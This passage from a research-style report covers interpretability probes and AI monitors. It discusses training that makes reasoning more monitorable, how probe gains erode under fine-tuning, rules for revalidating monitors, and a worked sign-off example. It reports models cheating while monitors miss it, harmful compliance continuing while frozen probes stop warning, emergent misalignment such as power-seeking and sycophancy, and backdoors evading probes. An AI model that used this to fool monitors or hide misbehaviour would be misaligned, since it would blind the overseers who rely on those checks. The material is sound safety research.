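False alarms on the coding task rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because a model rewarded for length alone wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 4% of its cheating.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour, not from more honest reports of the same behaviour. Bakker and Anwar swapped reasoning texts between the Qwen model before and after the training, and found that the earlier model could already turn the new reasoning into correct code. The training had mainly made such reasoning more common. Any existing probes would therefore need revalidation after this training, as they would after any other model update.

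The objective also helped a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor that read part of the reasoning became better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. New activation probes improved by 3 to 9 points, which suggests the training made the activations more readable too.

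### When the measure becomes the target

Optimising a measure can make it unreliable, as happened in the 512-word run. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this by using probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal. With frozen harmfulness probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests, so anyone still using those probes as monitors would have stopped seeing warnings even though the harmful behaviour continued.

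Training with probes that the researchers refitted throughout reduced harmful compliance. It also made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more honest under pressure, raising its score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. Linear probes fitted from scratch afterwards detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99.

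Even after refitting, the measure did not fully capture good behaviour. The models trained against harmfulness seldom refused outright, and often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one or produced broken text. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimisation.

The evidence is less settled for written reasoning. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, reinforcement learning taught models to hide their reasoning in some earlier studies and left it legible in others. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can improve monitorability, though the effect depends strongly on the training data.

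The choice of reward may matter too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the model 4 points when a monitor correctly reports the target behaviour, −2 when the monitor makes a false alarm or a miss, and 0 when it correctly reports nothing. This trains the model to satisfy one particular monitor. Openly showing the behaviour also scores higher than not showing it, so the reward alone does not discourage the behaviour. The paper also warns that the method does not guarantee general task accuracy.

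Bakker and Anwar's reward involves no monitor, so the model has no specific monitor to evade. Three language models from different developers, used as judges, all rated the reasoning as better after compression, and removing copies of the final answer from the reasoning hardly changed the results. After accounting for length, the model was also not meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning on request. But nobody has yet tested the reward on a model that adapts to evade monitoring.

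### Properties nobody chose

RECAP protects only the content the developer chose. On Pythia-160M, Dingeto tested words just outside the chosen 64. A probe for false claims about these words scored 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control, so the training gave no benefit. In the synthetic models, making some facts readable made others harder to read, but this did not happen in Pythia. If a developer protects "harmful request", RECAP probably won't help detect a form of deception discovered later.

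Steerling's list of named concepts is much longer, but the team fixed it before training, and most of the concepts describe what a text is about. Such topic labels may not reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts, typically rarer ones, did not activate at any strength when the team tried to steer the model with them, so the team added a training phase for steering.

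Bakker and Anwar's method is the most general of the three because it rewards any information the reasoning carries about the output, rather than a chosen property. However, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that this shared information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because a monitor may fail to extract it. The objective also does nothing to expose a motive that leaves no trace in the output.

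### Fine-tuning by someone else

Only RECAP has been tested directly to see whether its effect survives ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the effect disappeared. Dingeto removed the heads and trained the Pythia model on web text with the usual loss, fitting new probes at each stage.

| Steps without heads | AUROC, RECAP model | AUROC, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
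| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Nearly three quarters of the advantage was gone after 250 steps of further training, or about 16 million tokens, whereas the model had trained with heads on 500 million. Realignment could not restore it, because the loss also appeared with newly trained probes. Further training on text similar to the original training data eroded it just as much. These results come from single runs on a very small model, and a lighter update such as a LoRA adapter might do less damage.

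Applying the head loss at every tenth step slowed the decline. After 2,000 steps, fresh probes could identify the token eight positions back 89% of the time, compared with 99% at the start and 17% without any heads. For the presence of the 64 words, however, only about 37% to 55% of the advantage over the control remained. A developer can plan for this upkeep, but a customer who downloads and fine-tunes the weights has no reason to continue it and may not know that the heads existed.

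Steerling has been tested only in an easier case, in which Madsen and colleagues kept the module's training losses on during instruction tuning. The module's share of the scores rose from 88% to 89%, but named and unnamed concepts became less cleanly separated, with the measure of their overlap rising from 1.55 to 2.86. If a customer fine-tuned the model without those losses, the scores would still split exactly, because the module is part of the model, but the concepts' names could become wrong, as labels in a feature dictionary can.

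Bakker and Anwar leave open whether their gains survive further training. A customer who later trained such a model to give shorter reasoning would apply the same pressure that degraded GPT-OSS-120B in their first experiment.

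## Deciding when a change requires a new audit

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction a probe reads, shift the probe's false-alarm rate, or undo training that made a model readable, but it often does none of these. An operator who changes a model several times a month therefore needs a rule for when to retest its interpretability and audit tools. A revalidation trigger is an event after which the operator must retest a tool before relying on it.

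Revalidating a probe may only require re-scoring a few thousand stored prompts. A full audit also includes manual work, such as rereading the labels in a feature dictionary or trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and can take weeks. A sensible rule can therefore require revalidation much more often than a full audit.

Many organisations audit on a fixed schedule. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare schedules from annual to continuous, and judge that findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about security systems or governance. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases for every annual audit. Scheduled tests are still useful because customers' inputs can drift and chips can fail even when no one has changed the model.

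### Three rules and three changes

A chatbot's operator might make an 8-bit copy of the model, add a small adapter, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation). The operator could revalidate after every such change, only after changes above a size limit, or only after a quick check fails.

If the operator revalidates after every change, nobody has to guess which changes are harmless. Such guesses are often wrong. Training on 256 examples degraded some probes more than training on 800,000 degraded others, and the false-alarm rate tripled between two Llama models with almost identical activations. Revalidating every time also prevents an engineer with a deadline from arguing that an update is too minor to test. But the operator needs a written list of the changes that require revalidation, because even changing the batch size, which servers do constantly,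 moves activations by about 1%. If each test takes weeks of expert work, the rule will either block updates or turn the audit into a formality.

A size limit reserves new audits for the updates most likely to matter. It has some mathematical support, since a small enough change in the activations cannot change a linear probe's score much. But choosing what to measure is difficult. Quantisation alters nearly every weight, yet AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of Duan's quantised cells. It fell that far in 43% of the cells with a rank-16 adapter, which trains fewer than 1% as many parameters as the large matrix it modifies. A new system prompt changes no weights, so a limit based on weight changes would never trigger an audit for one.

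The distance that activations move is a better measure of an update's size, but most of that movement may be at right angles to the probe. An operator can instead measure just the movement along the probe and compare it with the threshold. That test is sound, but it checks the probe rather than measuring the size of the update.

If auditors wait for a check to fail before starting a new audit, they do that laborious work only when there is evidence that something is wrong. A check that runs on a schedule can also catch unintended changes, such as those caused by a damaged chip. But a pass means only that this check found nothing. The estimated-rate check, for example, uses only benign prompts, so it cannot detect a fall in the share of harmful prompts caught.

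| Change | Revalidate after every change | Revalidate above a limit on weights changed | Revalidate after a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | Usually finds nothing, but would expose a rotation folded into the weights | Triggers, usually without need | Usually passes, which saves work |
| Small adapter | Finds stale probes, but may miss a backdoor | May not trigger | Finds most shifted thresholds, but may miss a backdoor |
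| New system prompt | Works if the list of changes includes prompts | Never triggers | Works if the check uses the new prompt |

Changing the system prompt is the least studied of the three changes. In a transformer, each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so a new system prompt can change the activations for the same user message. Duan's twelve updates did not include a new system prompt, so they provide no failure rate for this change. It may also mislead audit tools, because instructions to play a role misled most of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested, and many system prompts give the model a role.

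A monitor that passes a check is also more likely to have a damaged threshold after some changes than after others. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check flagged 92% of damaged cases and cleared 90% of undamaged ones. Suppose 2% of quantised copies and 40% of adapters damage a monitor's threshold. About 0.2% of the quantised copies that pass the check would then be damaged cases, compared with about 6% of the adapters that pass.

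This favours different checks for different changes. Duan recommends revalidating by default after any fine-tuning, including small adapters, and running quick spot checks after quantisation. I think new system prompts should also trigger revalidation until someone has measured their effect. A full audit makes sense when a quick check fails and the repair does not work, when a successor replaces the model, or when people use the system for something the earlier audit did not cover.

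### Predicting which monitors will fail

A company with many monitors may not be able to revalidate them all at once. Duan tested whether it could predict the failures before running the updated model. The predictor uses three kinds of input:

1. a description of the case, including the model, the monitored property, the layer and the type of update;
2. the probe's performance on the old model, such as its AUROC and the share of positive prompts it catches at a fixed false-positive rate;
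3. the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the average positive and negative prompt compared with the spread within each group.

Standard machine-learning methods, such as random forests, predict the change in AUROC from these inputs. Duan graded the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated. To simulate an unfamiliar kind of update, Duan left one of the six update families out of the training data and predicted the results for that family. The average correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table, which predicts the average change in similar past cases.

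The test was easier than it sounds because two of the six families, separate adapters and the same adapters merged into the weights, had nearly identical effects on probes. When Duan left out one of them, the predictor could still learn from the other. Duan also reported the best of several methods and sets of inputs, which makes the result look slightly better than an operator should expect. For an unseen model, the predictor scored 0.67 and the lookup table 0.64, a gain smaller than the 0.05 threshold for success that Duan had set in advance.

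The ranking could still save a lot of work. When an operator could check only 30% of the cells, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. Checking 30% of the cells at random would find about 30% of the large drops. If the 38 points are a gain over random checking, the predictor found about 68% at best and missed almost a third.

Duan calls the predictor's role "triage, not certification". A predictor can rank monitors correctly and still underestimate how much each one will degrade. Suppose the predicted losses in AUROC for three monitors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the actual losses are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. The rank correlation is 1, but all three monitors lost more than 0.05, and an operator would have had no warning from the predictions. The predictor also uses only information from before the update, so two adapters of the same type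 get the same prediction even if one is trained on poisoned data. And because it predicts AUROC, it could rank a monitor as safe when its false-alarm rate is about to triple.

### Watching a model during fine-tuning

Measurements taken during training can also trigger a test. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) takes a lot of computation, so the method monitors the model's activations for warning signs.

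1. Before fine-tuning, they find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To do so, they give the model system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's.
2. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations.
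3. They record how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began.
4. A regression model turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and raises an alarm above 6%.

They fitted the regression on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using LoRA fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous, meaning GPT-4o judged more than 6% of their scored answers to be misaligned. The monitor missed about four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test did.

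The low false-alarm rate is partly due to an easy dataset. About three fifths of the safe checkpoints came from training on number sequences, which Nghiem and colleagues had expected to cause misalignment but barely changed the models. They therefore tested matched harmless and harmful versions of a fourth dataset. Harmless training also shifted the activations substantially, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished it from harmful training.

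A limit on the total amount of movement would have been a poor trigger for a new audit, like other limits on the size of a change. Two of the Llama fine-tunes had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

The seven directions come from the original model and stay frozen, so they too can become outdated. The regression partly avoids this problem because it learns which movements accompany misbehaviour, whether or not the "honesty" direction still represents honesty. But the relationship between movement and misbehaviour can change with the training method. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the drift reached nearly its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that a new architecture, a longer run or a different starting model may require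 recalibration. Their calibration took 12 training runs per model, most of them on data meant to cause harm.

Nghiem and colleagues intend an alarm to prompt behavioural tests, not to replace them. The absence of an alarm is not evidence that other instruments still work, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that a personal-data probe reads while leaving the model well behaved.

### One update from release candidate to sign-off

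A fictional company uses a probe to detect attempts to obtain other people's personal data through its customer-service assistant. Its engineers have fine-tuned the model on 20,000 new conversations and want to release the result. Before testing, the company writes down the standards the probe must meet. It may flag at most 1.5% of benign prompts, and it must catch at least 75% of the company's secret canary prompts overall and at least 65% in each of four categories.

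An engineer first confirms what is being tested by checking that the test server reports the expected hashes for the weights, chat template, system prompt, probe and threshold. If outsiders also need proof, the company could use attestation.

The engineer next runs a positive control by sending 20 prompts that reliably set off the alarm in production, but none sets it off now. A stale probe or a broken test could explain this, so the engineer loads the old model on the same server. It triggers no alarms either, so the update can't be the only cause. The engineer finds that the new serving software is sending the probe activations from the wrong layer. After the engineer fixes this, the old model triggers all 20 alarms.

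The engineer then scores 10,000 stored benign prompts and 400 canaries, 100 in each category.

| Probe and threshold | Benign prompts flagged | Canaries caught | Caught in the worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original probe and threshold | 1.0% | 80% | 72% |
| New model, nothing adjusted | 4.1% | 62% | 41% |
| New model, threshold re-set | 1.0% | 39% | 18% |
| New model, probe realigned, threshold re-set | 1.0% | 71% | 52% |
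| New model, probe retrained, threshold re-set | 1.0% | 82% | 74% |

The probe's false alarms rose while its detection rate fell. A rise in every score would have increased both, so the probe now ranks prompts less well. With a reset threshold, it catches only 39% of the canaries. The engineer tries realignment, which needs no labels, but the realigned probe still misses the company's standards. Retraining the probe on the old labelled prompts, run through the new model, meets them. Because those labels were available, the engineer could have skipped realignment.

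The engineer has already used the same canaries to judge four versions, and picking the best of several tends to overstate how well it performs. The company has kept a second set of 400 canaries for one final test. On these, the retrained probe catches 79% overall and 71% in the worst category. With only 100 canaries in that category, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be below the 65% minimum. The reviewer, who did not work on the update, notes this uncertainty in the sign-off and asks for more canaries in that category before the next release.

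The probe's results provide little evidence about whether the new conversations introduced a backdoor. Because a supplier provided the conversations, a separate team searches them and tests the model's behaviour before the reviewer signs.

The company releases the update to 5% of customers and keeps the old version ready. It has decided in advance to roll back if the alarm rate on live traffic doubles or halves, or if a known test prompt stops setting off the alarm. A rollback must restore the old weights, probe, threshold, template and system prompt together, because the retrained probe may be as unreliable on the old model as the original probe was on the new one. If retraining had also failed, the company would have kept the old version in service.

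### Records for a later investigator

Suppose a customer's data leaks six months later, and an investigator wants to know why the probe raised no alarm. The investigator needs more than the conversation to reproduce the probe's reading.

| Record | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy and its hash, with any adapter and the quantisation settings |
| Instrument | The probe's direction and offset, its layer, the tokens it reads and how it combines their scores |
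| Threshold | The value, and when it was in force |
| Reference data | The benign prompts, canaries and labels, with their scores before and after the update |
| Software | The versions of the serving software, chat template and system prompt, the number format, batch size and type of chip |
| Event | The exact tokens, the probe's score and whether the alarm went off |

Nobody can rebuild deleted weights from a hash, so the hash alone is not enough. The reference data show whether the probe was working at the time. Without them, the investigator could reproduce a low score but not tell whether the conversation looked harmless or the probe was out of date.

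Storing every activation would take a lot of storage. At one layer with 4,096 entries of two bytes each, a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 megabytes, so a million such conversations a day take about 8 terabytes. Storing only the tokens, at four bytes each, takes about 4 gigabytes a day, and the investigator can recompute the activations by running the tokens through the stored model. The recomputed score may differ slightly from the logged one because of rounding. If the logged score is 0.799 and the recomputed score is 0.801, the replay has reproduced the reading well, even if the threshold was 0.8 and the verdict changes.

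### What the rules require after a change

Official rules in Europe and the United States cover changes to AI systems, but none of those described here explicitly requires revalidating a probe, feature dictionary or explanation method. Some of the duties they impose could still apply to these tools indirectly.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the core requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law (Annex I).

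The requirement to keep logs has the same dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on the market. The article lists specific entries, such as when each use began and ended and who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems. A provider could therefore comply without recording a probe's score or threshold, which an investigator would need.

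A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new one after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release, if the provider specified those changes in advance and the initial assessment covered them.

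This trigger depends on a change's effect and on whether the provider planned for it, not on its size. A quantised copy that the original assessment covered would not count as a substantial modification. An unplanned adapter might count if it made the system less accurate, and so might a system prompt that gave the system a new purpose. But a provider often has to test the changed system to find out whether the change affected compliance. If the provider relies on a probe to meet one of the Act's requirements, a stale probe could affect compliance too, so the provider would have good reason to test it.

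The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems on the market according to a written plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The amended *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, so the duties on monitoring and new conformity assessments have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. If a system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, its provider will have to comply in full once the system's design changes significantly.

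The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could include a promise to retest an explanation tool after each retraining, but the statute does not require one.

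For US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three regulators issued jointly on 17 April 2026, ties the timing of validation partly to the "frequency and scope of model changes". It also recommends continuous monitoring, an inventory of models and adequate documentation. It mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess whether a model is sound, but does not discuss rechecking them after the model changes. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf). *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, explains that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

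The guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a bank's chatbot is outside its scope. A probe that reads the chatbot's activations may still be covered, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical or similar theories to turn data into estimates, and the probe is a statistical classifier. If so, the guidance would encourage, but not require, the bank to validate the probe and monitor its performance.

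A later OCC document (2026) gives bank examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It covers performance monitoring, testing, documentation and auditability, and suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences. These are illustrative considerations for examiners' judgement, so a bank would not automatically break a rule by never retesting a probe after a fine-tune.
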